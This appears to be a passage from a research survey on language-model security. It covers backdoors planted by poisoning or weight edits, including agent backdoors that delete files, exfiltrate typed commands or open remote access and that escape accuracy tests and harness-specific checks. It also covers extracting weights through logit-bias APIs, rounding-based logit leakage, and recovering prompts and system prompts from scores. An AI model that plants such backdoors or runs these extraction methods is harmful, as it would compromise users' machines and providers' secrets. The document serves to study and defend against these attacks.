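In these experiments, a reader who knew what to look for could find the triggers in the prompt. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the length of the input as the trigger, so the attacker adds nothing to the text. Language models encode the position of each token to keep track of word order, and a model can learn to behave differently once the input passes a certain number of tokens.

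On a news classification task, four small open models gave the attacker's chosen answer to at least 96% of inputs of the length that triggers the backdoor. The clean model gave that answer 25% of the time, because it was correct for about a quarter of the articles. The researchers also changed the position numbers that a model received for short articles. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect, but doubling the distances between tokens raised the rate of the attacker's answer from 24% to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The backdoor evidently responds to how far apart tokens are rather than to a word or phrase common in long articles.

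To test whether a backdoor survives retraining, Wen and colleagues used programming data to train a model to reveal its system prompt when the input was long enough, then retrained it on news classification. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The retrained model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for one that never had the backdoor, so a developer running an ordinary accuracy test would have no reason to suspect that any of the backdoor remained.

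The 40% figure comes from one combination of backdoor and new task, so it is not a general survival rate. A rarer trigger may survive better. The length threshold in the leak experiments was 64 tokens, and the news data includes longer articles, so some of the clean training examples probably met the trigger condition but had normal answers, which directly trains the model against the backdoor. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues mixed such contradictory examples into the poisoned training data. Raising their number from 20 to 100 lowered the success rate from 97% to 78% for a trigger that required one exact length, but only from 98% to 95% for one that covered every length above a threshold.

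The backdoor's threshold is also imprecise. With the threshold set at 64 tokens, the model leaked its system prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, and it did not leak the prompt every time until 67 tokens. A tester therefore has some chance of finding the backdoor by accident.

Users can activate a length trigger without the attacker's help, since conversations grow longer as they continue. In a simulation, a model had learned to produce an email command containing the conversation so far. It did this correctly in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones, though the last group had only 32 trials. In practice, a leak depends on the surrounding software carrying out such commands without confirmation.

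### Backdoors that later training activates

In these experiments the backdoor already worked before the developer's training began. In *BadBone*, by contrast, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers whose backdoor is meant to work only after the developer has adapted the model to a new task. The developer does this through visual prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Instead, the developer learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border, and adds it to every picture so that the model can perform the new task. The attacker imitates this process while poisoning the model, so that the learned pattern and the trigger together produce the attacker's answer.

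With a common network, ResNet50, the adapted models assigned 97% to 99% of triggered pictures to the target class on three tasks, compared with 11% to 23% for clean models. The attack also worked when the victim used a fixed patch instead of a border, and when the attacker had only a similar dataset in place of the victim's own. When the attacker's dataset contained faces and the victim's task was recognising animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79% of the time. However, the adapted model classified only 11.5% of clean pictures correctly, which is close to guessing among ten classes, so the victim would discard the model.

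The evidence that the backdoor is dormant before adaptation is weaker. Yang and colleagues added the trigger to ordinary ImageNet photographs, without the learned border, and found that the poisoned model chose the target class 0.10% of the time, the same as a clean one. But this test changed the kind of picture as well as removing the border, so triggered pictures from the new task, shown without the border, would have been a fairer comparison. In the same test, the clean and poisoned ResNet50 models had identical error rates of 24.16% on triggered photographs. But the poisoned models misclassify about 28% of photographs with no trigger, so the identical rates look like a mistake in the data.

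An attentive developer might notice that error rate, since the clean model's is about 24%. The poisoned model is also attractive because it scores 91% on one of the new tasks after adaptation, against 52% for the clean model. It does better because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* adds that the attack works only if the victim follows the provider's instructions for matching old classes to new ones, and that researchers have no record of its real use.

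Yang and colleagues show activation by adaptation in a broad sense, since the victim never changes the weights. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the developer's ordinary fine-tuning activates the backdoor. The poison makes up 0.1% of the text on which a language model first trains. The backdoor rarely works at that stage because the model has not yet learned the chat format in which the target behaviour appears. Fine-tuning teaches it the format. For one design in a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate after fine-tuning was 92.0%. Two further rounds of training did not weaken the backdoor. The rate was 91.3% after training on people's preferences between answers and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

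These rates count a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a 7.6% chance of success on each would be enough to produce a 92% rate. The measure suits an agent that meets the same trigger many times, but it makes the backdoor look stronger than it would under the single-attempt measures used in other studies. With a rare string as the trigger, the same model reached only 13.1% after fine-tuning, even with 32 attempts.

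### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

If clean examples barely weaken a backdoor, adding more should make little difference. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text suited to its size, so the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a rare string. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training text.

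The researchers found much the same when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones. Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for a general preference, which ordinary answers contradict.

Gibberish is easy to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so 250 poisoned documents is not a safe estimate for other behaviours or for the largest models. The estimate also doesn't cover whether the backdoor remains in the finished product. Zhan and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues among those who found that fine-tuning on clean data makes a backdoor less successful.

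A backdoor for a simple task can require even fewer poisoned examples. With 90, Wen and colleagues' length trigger worked on 91% of inputs on average, although the results varied by more than 8 points. Backdooring an agent seems to require far more, at least if the backdoor has to work on unfamiliar projects.

### When the model can run commands

A backdoor in a chat model produces text that someone still has to act on. In a coding agent, a program called the harness carries out the model's commands on the user's computer. In *Kerkoporta* (November 2026), Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Northeastern University and Microsoft trained backdoors into two small Qwen models for such agents. The trigger is in something the model reads while working, such as a project file. The model then issues a harmful command, which the harness runs with the agent's permissions. One version deleted the user's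 working files, another sent the attacker every command the user typed, and a third let the attacker connect to the computer.

On tasks like those in training, the attack succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. On five public software projects the models had not trained on, average success rates were 33% to 63% with one poisoned example for every four clean ones, and 84% to 95% with one for every two. The clean set had about 2,400 solved tasks, so these ratios correspond to roughly 600 and 1,200 poisoned examples. Syros and colleagues did not vary the number of clean tasks, so we can't tell whether the number of poisoned examples or their proportion mattered. Either way, an attacker who publishes the finished model and controls all of its training data can include enough of them.

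Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the models worse at ordinary programming, so the researchers added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows the average score on two programming benchmarks and the success rate of the version that leaks commands, both as percentages.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
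| 4 billion parameters, clean | 31.0 | 42.9 | not applicable |
| Backdoored | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| After 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion parameters, clean | 40.9 | 54.3 | not applicable |
| Backdoored | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| After 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

Syros and colleagues say the backdoored models can outperform the clean ones, which would give people a reason to download them. By average score, the smaller model outperformed its clean version on one of the two benchmarks. The larger model scored below its clean version on both, partly because it ran out of time more often. The comparison also lacks a clean model trained with the same reinforcement learning, which might have done better than either.

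The backdoor was as strong after reinforcement learning as before. Syros and colleagues conclude that training on good behaviour is not an effective defence, but their experiment supports this only for a brief round of reinforcement learning, run by the attacker on 100 to 200 tasks. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the developer also fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples, which removed most of a similar backdoor. A developer who uses both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning should expect a weaker backdoor, though even a 7% success rate is serious when a single success leaks the user's credentials.

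The backdoor also depended on the model's written reasoning. The poisoned examples included a sentence in which the model noted the trigger before acting. Without that sentence, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. Someone who read the full reasoning could therefore notice the attack, but the agent's final reply may mention only the requested task.

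An agent can pass a test in one harness and fail it in another. The models had trained on examples from Claude Code, where the attack succeeded 97% and 91% of the time. The rates were 74% and 77% in a second harness, and 37% and 63% in a third. The researchers also made a version that worked only when a particular Claude Code tool was available. It succeeded 63% and 95% of the time with the tool and never without it, so a developer who tested the model in a harness without that tool would find no sign of an attack.

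Attackers may not need to train the model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), on Microsoft's security blog, describes poisoned datasets and poisoned published models as ways to run code on a victim's machine. Another Microsoft team edited the weights directly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons was enough to make an agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. Later fine-tuning would probably leave such a backdoor largely intact, because neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs receive almost no gradient from clean data. This prediction is based on how training works rather than on a reported test.

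## Recovering a model's hidden details from its scores

Backdoors mainly threaten people who train on or run someone else's model, but the scores a model returns can also reveal weights and design choices that its owner may want to keep secret. In March 2024, two groups showed that a paying customer could work out the size of an internal layer of a commercial language model by sending it a great many short requests. For two older models, one of the groups also recovered almost the entire layer.

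### The softmax bottleneck

In its last step, a language model turns a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$, into logits. It does this by multiplying the vector by an output matrix $W$, which has one row for each of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The number $d$ is the model's hidden size, which is much smaller than its vocabulary. The LLaMA models, for example, have hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A model with a hidden size of 4,096 can therefore vary its 32,000 logits in only 4,096 independent ways, whatever the prompt. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

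In an invented example, a model has five tokens and a hidden size of two. A caller who doesn't know the hidden size sends three prompts and receives these logits:

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 | 4 |

Row B is not a multiple of row A, so the model can vary its logits in at least two ways. Row C is twice row A minus row B, so it doesn't add a third. Every further prompt will also give a combination of A and B, so the caller can conclude that the hidden size is two.

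In general, if the columns of a matrix $Z$ are the logits for $n$ prompts and the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors behind them, then

$$Z = WH, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Z) \le d$$

The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a linear combination of the others. It rises by one with each prompt the caller adds until it reaches $d$, then stays there.

The bottleneck also lets a caller compute missing logits and identify the model. In every row of the example, token 3's logit is the sum of the first two, token 4's is twice the first minus the second, and token 5's is the second minus the first. If a new prompt gives logits of 5 and 2 for the first two tokens, the caller can compute the other three as 7, 8 and −3 without requesting them. These rules also identify the model, since a model with a different output matrix would almost certainly break them.

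At best, the caller can recover $W$ this way up to multiplication by an unknown invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$, because replacing $W$ with $WG$ and every hidden vector $h$ with $G^{-1}h$ leaves all the logits the same. For example, doubling the first column of $W$ and halving the first number in every hidden vector doesn't change any logit.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column of $Z$ is an exact linear combination of the others. Researchers therefore compute the singular values of $Z$, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction, and look for the point where they drop sharply to near zero. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six public models. In five of them, the drop came at the true hidden size or one below it. In GPT-2 Small, it came at 757 instead of 768 because the model uses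 only 757 of its dimensions.

### Scores the interface does not return

Commercial interfaces did not return full lists of logits in 2024, but several returned the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and let callers add token biases. As in the earlier example about the capital of Australia, a caller can use a bias to bring a hidden token into view and then correct for it. If the interface shows several tokens, the caller can compare token $i$, which has a large bias $B$, with a reference token $R$ that has none. From their log-probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$, the difference between the original logits is

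$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

An interface that shows five tokens per request reveals four such gaps, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 requests for each prompt.

Tighter limits slow this down but don't prevent it. Suppose the interface shows only the top token's probability and allows only a bias of −1. Lowering the score of "Melbourne" by 1 raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.705 to 0.721, which is enough to calculate that "Melbourne" originally had a probability of 0.035.

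A caller can measure the gaps between logits even if the interface returns no scores, as long as it accepts biases and always picks the most likely token. The caller raises the bias on "Melbourne" until it replaces "Canberra" as the answer. This happens at a bias of 3, which is the gap between their logits. Carlini and colleagues' most precise method of this kind needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 for their best method with five visible scores.

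### What the two studies of 2024 recovered

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that every hidden size they found was correct. The table gives the hidden sizes and what the requests cost in US dollars.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
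| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the output matrix only for ada and babbage. They write at one point that this attack worked on all five models, but their results table lists the other three as not attempted, to protect the weights. After they corrected for the unknown matrix $G$, the typical error in a weight was less than 0.001. They then deleted the data. OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use.

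The output matrix is a small part of a model: in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, its 4,096 × 32,000 entries are about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to the nonlinear layers below, and they expect no immediate practical harm from the extraction of this matrix. The result matters more as a precedent, because nobody had previously extracted exact weights from a commercial language model through its public interface.

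Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and did publish a figure for GPT-3.5. They collected nearly 6,000 full lists of scores from a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. The interface returned log-probabilities instead of logits, but subtracting each list's average removes the constant that the softmax introduces, and the resulting lists are subject to the same limit on rank.

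The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, but Finlayson and colleagues estimated the hidden size at 4,096. They reasoned that developers usually choose powers of two and that errors in the data can only raise the apparent rank. A hidden size of 4,096 would look like 4,600 if 504 of the lists, about one in twelve, were corrupted, but the researchers don't show that so many were. Developers also don't always choose powers of two. Carlini and colleagues found a hidden size of 1,536 in babbage-002, and three times that is 4,608, which lies within the measured range. The data support an upper limit of about 4,650, and 4,096 is a reasonable guess below it that OpenAI has not publicly confirmed.

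Finlayson and colleagues then guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 do. They note that the total could be much higher if the model used a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token.

### How the providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper doesn't describe those changes, but it recommends several defenses. One is to ban requests that use both token biases and log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Replacing biases with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack, but some developers use biases to steer a model's style or restrict its output. A provider could also add noise to the scores or pad the output matrix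 with fake dimensions. The researchers used padding to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024.

According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI appeared to rely on the high cost of working without log-probabilities. They doubt this is enough, because the cost falls once someone has mapped the space of a model's possible outputs. The caller then needs only $d$ logits to calculate the rest, as in the five-token example. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 4,096, that would cut the requests for each new prompt from about 20,000 to about 800. One person could do the expensive mapping and publish it for everyone else. Cheaper access to full lists of scores would also help anyone trying to reconstruct another person's private input from them.

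They still advise providers to leave the interfaces open, since customers could use the same information to check what they are buying. In a test with Pythia-70M, a small public model, the logits from one training checkpoint fitted only that checkpoint's output space, and not even those of the checkpoints immediately before and after it. If a company quietly replaced its model, the output space would change. If the logits changed but the space did not, the company might have edited a hidden system prompt or updated only some of the layers. Customers could also detect a company selling an open model under its own name, unless it had fine-tuned the model first.

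### Logits that leak through rounding

Token choices and biases can reveal the gaps between logits, but in exact arithmetic they can't reveal the logits themselves. Adding 100 to every logit in the Australian example would change neither the probabilities nor the winner under any set of biases. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that rounding reveals the missing information.

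Rounding can reveal a difference between two models' logits even when their probabilities are identical. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, so it can store numbers 0.01 apart just below 10 but only 0.1 apart above 10. One model gives tokens A and B the logits 9.50 and 9.00, and another gives them 9.40 and 8.90. The gap is 0.50 in both models, so the probabilities are the same. A caller then adds 0.50 to A's logit and 1.04 to B's. In the first model the sums are 10.00 and 10.04, which both round to 10.0, so A wins if the program settles ties in A's favour. In the second model the sums are 9.90 and 9.94, which need no rounding, so B wins.

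The 32-bit numbers in the programs Chen and Gong tested behave the same way at powers of two. At 32, for instance, the spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles from about two millionths to about four millionths. A caller can choose biases that carry two tokens' logits across such a boundary, watch which token wins, and so narrow down the original logits until only one value remains.

Chen and Gong prove that 52 requests are enough to recover the exact logits of two tokens, but only under several conditions. The model must compute exactly the same logits each time it receives the prompt. The program must add each bias in one rounded step, always pick the highest result, and settle ties by a fixed rule. The caller must also know roughly how large the logits are.

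The last condition mattered in their tests on 11 public models with between 14 million and 4 billion parameters. They ran 64 prompts on each model, which gave 704 model-prompt pairs. They first assumed a single range of logits for each model, chosen by looking at the true logits for other prompts, which a real caller couldn't do. The method recovered 504 pairs exactly, returned 103 wrong answers and failed to decide on 97. All the failures occurred where the logits lay outside the assumed range. A version that searched many ranges and switched to other tokens when needed recovered 632 pairs and returned no wrong answers, though the researchers ran this comparison on stored logits. It recovered all 704 when they allowed biases larger than 100 for two of the models.

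They also attacked vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs that developers commonly use to run open models, through the same kind of interface a customer would use. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the searching version of the attack succeeded on all 128 prompts in each program and needed about 120 requests per prompt. Half of these prompts had not been used to develop the method.

Chen and Gong did not test any commercial services, where the requirement for identical logits may be hard to meet. When they processed prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time, 15 of 16 recovered pairs differed, because batch size slightly changes the model's arithmetic. Finlayson and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that OpenAI's interface returned slightly different scores for the same request. Occasional wrong tokens are less of an obstacle. When 10% of the responses were flipped at random, Chen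 and Gong still recovered 2,502 of 2,520 pairs by repeating each comparison until the evidence was strong enough, which took about five times as many queries.

For each prompt, the attacker learns the level of the logits, a single number that has no effect on the probabilities. Its main use is to complete the output matrix. The gaps between logits leave one part of the matrix undetermined, a row of numbers that could be added to every row without changing any gap. Chen and Gong filled it in for a tiny model with 512 tokens and a hidden size of 64, and so recovered the whole matrix up to the usual unknown $G$. They needed about 1.4 million token choices for 96 prompts, 98% of them to find the gaps with the older kind of search. At the same rate, a vocabulary of 100,000 would require about 2.7 million choices per prompt. Carlini and colleagues' faster search might reduce that to 370,000, which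 is still a lot when the attack needs thousands of prompts.

The leak is also easy to close by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. The two models in the three-digit example then both start from 0 and −0.50, so they respond identically to any bias. Chen and Gong compared responses from models whose logits differed only by a constant. Under the usual procedure, 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons gave different tokens. Subtracting the maximum before adding the biases reduced this to zero, but subtracting it afterward left the number unchanged. Subtracting first changed none of the chosen tokens in 9,216 trials with random biases, but it changed some when Chen and Gong deliberately gave two tokens nearly equal scores.

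### What top-k scores leave undetermined

A provider that refuses biases but returns top-k scores gives away less. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out how much a single response of this kind leaves open. They measure the uncertainty as the greatest possible distance between two distributions that both fit the response. The distance is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities:

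$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

If the interface returns true probabilities, the caller can subtract their sum from 1 to find the hidden tail mass, which is the total probability of all the hidden tokens. The greatest possible distance equals this tail mass if the vocabulary is large enough.

Suppose an interface returns only the top five probabilities, which are 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. They add up to 0.88, so the tail mass is 0.12. No hidden token can have a probability above 0.03, since it would then be in the top five. The tail mass might be split equally among four hidden tokens, with 0.03 each, or among four different ones. These two distributions agree on the five visible tokens and differ by 0.03 on each of eight hidden ones, so the distance between them is ½ × 8 × 0.03 = 0.12. The example needs at least eight hidden tokens, which any real vocabulary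 has.

The caller knows much less if the interface returns raw logits for the top five, because these show only how the visible tokens compare with one another. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each of the 99,995 hidden tokens could be almost as likely as the fifth visible one. Their combined probability could then be anything from zero to

$$\frac{99{,}995 \times 0.03}{0.88 + 99{,}995 \times 0.03} \approx 0.9997$$

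Nie and colleagues measured both quantities on a small Qwen3 model they had fine-tuned on mathematics problems. With the top 20 tokens visible, the uncertainty averaged 0.176 for true probabilities and 0.908 for raw logits. Most interfaces that return scores return log-probabilities, so the smaller figure usually applies.

These limits apply to a single response. A caller who can set biases can reveal the hidden tokens a few at a time. Someone who combines responses to many prompts may also be able to use the softmax bottleneck to rule out some possibilities, and Nie and colleagues' calculation doesn't cover this.

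Hiding the tail also does little to stop someone from copying the model's abilities. The fine-tuning had raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 4.0% to 44.6%. Nie and colleagues tried to transfer this improvement to a fresh copy of the original model. The students in the table all trained on the same kind of problems but received different information from the teacher.

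| What the student received | Student's score (%) | Share of the teacher's gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k scores along the problem text | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Full scores along the problem text | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Solutions written by the teacher | 43.0 | 96.1 |

The students with top-k scores may have learned almost nothing from the teacher. A control trained on encyclopedia text with no teacher scored 7.4%, which differs from the students' result by 1.4 points, about one standard error with 500 test questions. The 2,000 written solutions transferred nearly the whole skill because a solution shows the reasoning. The refusal backdoor in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, passed to students mainly through logits. A provider that wants to prevent imitation therefore has to control who collects its model's text, whatever it does about scores.

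### Scores and biases at the end of 2026

The most capable commercial models mostly no longer return scores. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they return no scores, but it can be in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

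The most recent information on Anthropic and Google comes from a survey of interfaces in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, April 2026). Either company may have changed its policy since then.

| Interface | Scores returned | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | November 2026 |
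| Anthropic's Claude | None | April 2026 |
| Google's Gemini | Top 20 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure | Top 5 | April 2026 |

It is less clear whether callers can still set token biases. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the technical reference for one of its interfaces, still describes biases from −100 to 100 and up to 20 log-probabilities per token. It says that newer reasoning models may not support every option, but does not list which models accept biases. The GPT-6 guide does not list biases among the settings developers must remove, and neither document says whether GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model that appears in the reference's examples, accepts them. An unofficial copy of Microsoft's Azure guide from August 2025 listed both biases and log-probabilities as unavailable with reasoning models. Liu and colleagues recorded whether callers could adjust settings such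 as temperature, but not whether they could set biases.

The answer matters because the remaining attacks depend on biases. If a model returns no scores but accepts biases of up to 100, the limit in most of Chen and Gong's tests, a patient caller could still search for the gaps between its logits, as long as the model picks its tokens predictably. If the model neither returns scores nor accepts biases, no published method recovers its full list of scores, as Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2024. Customers then also can't use the model's output space to check whether a company has replaced the model they are paying for.

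## Recovering private inputs from scores and ordinary text

The scores a model returns depend on its input as well as its weights. The input may contain a photograph, a system prompt or a customer's details, which the person who sees the output may have no right to see. Researchers have recovered some of this information from scores, and some from the output text alone.

### What lies behind a yes or no

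In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple tested three vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. They showed each model a picture, asked whether it contained a particular object, and required a one-word reply. They then tried to infer other facts about the picture from the numbers the model computed to choose that word. Some pictures were computer-generated scenes of coloured solids, and others were ordinary photographs.

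They used linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each input number by a learned weight and add up the results. Some probes took the model's hidden states (its internal activations) as input, and others took its final scores. To build a probe for colour, they trained it on these numbers from many pictures, along with the correct colours, then tested it on new pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models.

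| What the probe reads | Object's colour | Object's size | Object's material | Person in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 12 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Top two scores | 14 | 55 | 51 | 50 |
| Only the 20 scores an interface would show | 47 | 68 | 60 | 59 |
| 66 to 82 scores, two per layer of the model | 80 | 77 | 69 | 78 |
| Hidden states | 81 | 86 | 81 | 94 |

The top two scores, for "yes" and "no", reveal almost nothing about these four properties. On the generated scenes, two scores explained less than a quarter of the variation in how much noise Fedzechkina and colleagues had added to a picture, while 66 to 82 scores explained 89% to 95%. These results don't support their claim that even two scores predict the amount of noise with high accuracy.

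The larger sets of scores reveal nearly as much about colour as the hidden states do. They also compare well with intermediate predictions, which researchers obtain by converting each layer's activations into a guess at the next token. The intermediate predictions for "yes" and "no" supply the same number of values, but a linear probe reading them identified the colour only 65% of the time. For people in photographs, a small neural network reading the intermediate predictions reached 91% accuracy.

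The colour results are less alarming than they look, because the question often named the colour, as in "yellow sphere", so the probe may only be recovering what the questioner typed. When Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the cases, probes could still recover properties that the question did not mention, but less accurately. The result for people is better evidence, since none of those questions asked about a person.

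The 20-score test is the most realistic. Many interfaces that return scores show only the 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers hid the rest and filled each gap with the lowest visible score. The probes then detected a person 59% of the time, which is weak evidence about any one photograph. For two properties of the generated scenes, probes did better than chance after training on about 100 labelled queries and improved little beyond 5,000. Once a probe is trained, an attacker needs the scores from only one answer about the victim's picture, but a service would normally return those scores only to the person who sent the picture.

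A successful probe shows that the numbers contain information, but it doesn't show that the model used that information to answer. For example, a person in the background might slightly raise the score of some unrelated word without changing the balance between "yes" and "no". To show that the model used a fact, researchers have to change the fact and see whether the answer changes. Fedzechkina and colleagues did this by adding noise to photographs that contained the object. As they added more, one model's average probability of "yes" fell from 84% to 3%. The probe results alone can't show whether a model used colour or the presence of people to answer.

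They also suggest that such extra information explains how students inherit a teacher's biases when they train on its logits. That fits the distillation experiments, but this study trained no students.

### Reconstructing a whole prompt

An attacker uses a probe to answer one question chosen in advance, while language model inversion tries to recover the entire prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first showed that a single set of next-token probabilities contains traces of text from much earlier. They replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages. The change still affected the probabilities many words later, mainly those of unlikely tokens.

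They then trained an inverter, a small language model that takes the probabilities as input and outputs a guess at the prompt. They trained it on 2.3 million instructions, each paired with Llama 2's probabilities for the first token of the reply. The inverter recovered 27% of new prompts exactly from the base model and 23% from the chat version. It needed nearly all of the 32,000 probabilities to work well.

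Many of the other guesses had the right topic and sentence structure but the wrong names. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* came back as one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. This limits the harm, since names are often the private part of a prompt.

If an interface hides its scores but accepts biases, searching for all 32,000 probabilities at ten requests each would take 320,000 requests for one prompt.

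*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of scores an attacker needs. Because of the softmax bottleneck, about as many scores as the model's hidden size can replace the full list. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, about 4,200 scores replace 32,000. The attacker doesn't need to know the output matrix, because the matrix transforms every hidden vector in the same way and the inverter can learn to use the transformed vectors.

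Nazir and colleagues used the saving to read scores from many steps of the reply instead of one. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2's chat version. The first column of results is for prompts like those in training, and the other two are for prompts from different collections.

| Method | Access | Similar prompts | Programming requests | Conversations |
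|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best request to reveal the prompt | Text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Earlier inverter that reads only text | Text | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Morris and colleagues | All scores, one step | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Nazir and colleagues | About 4,200 scores at each of 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

On programming requests, an inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23% of prompts when given 16 steps and 57% when given 32. More steps help partly because a reply tends to repeat or paraphrase its prompt, and may not get to the later parts of the prompt until later in the reply. Some of what the inverter recovers is therefore also visible in the reply's text.

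The attack still needs a lot of data. Nazir and colleagues trained on about two million prompts, and storing 16 steps for each took more than 500 gigabytes. Reading 64 steps of one reply takes about 270,000 scores. If an interface reveals four scores per request, as some did in 2024, the attacker needs about 67,000 requests with the same hidden prompt. An attacker could make that many requests with a system prompt that a company adds to every conversation, but not with a message that someone sent once.

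System prompts, however, were much harder to recover. On a measure of word overlap where 100 is a perfect match, the inverter scored 38 and 34 on two collections of them, and 51 and 44 after further training on 50 examples from each. The inverter also depends on the model it was trained for. On Mistral it scored 38 for ordinary prompts, compared with 61 for the text-only inverter. An attacker may not need scores for models without chat training. The most effective request to reveal the prompt recovered 65% of the conversation prompts from the base version of Llama 2, compared with 35% for Nazir and colleagues' inverter.

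### Secrets that shape a story

A secret in the prompt can affect the words of a reply even when the model never states it. The text-only inverter in the table exploits this, which contradicts Morris and colleagues' conclusion that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and always choose the most likely token.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained its secret word, but one by Claude Opus 4.6, whose secret was "lighthouse", described an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A reader model then saw two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

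The next table shows how often readers picked the right story. In the last column, the writer had instructions to avoid every theme or image connected with the word.

| Writer | Read by the same model (%) | Read by Opus 4.6 (%) | Read by DeepSeek V3.2 (%) | Told to avoid associations, read by the same model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 76.7 | 64.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 66.7 | 25.0 |
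| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 66.2 | 56.7 | 26.0 |
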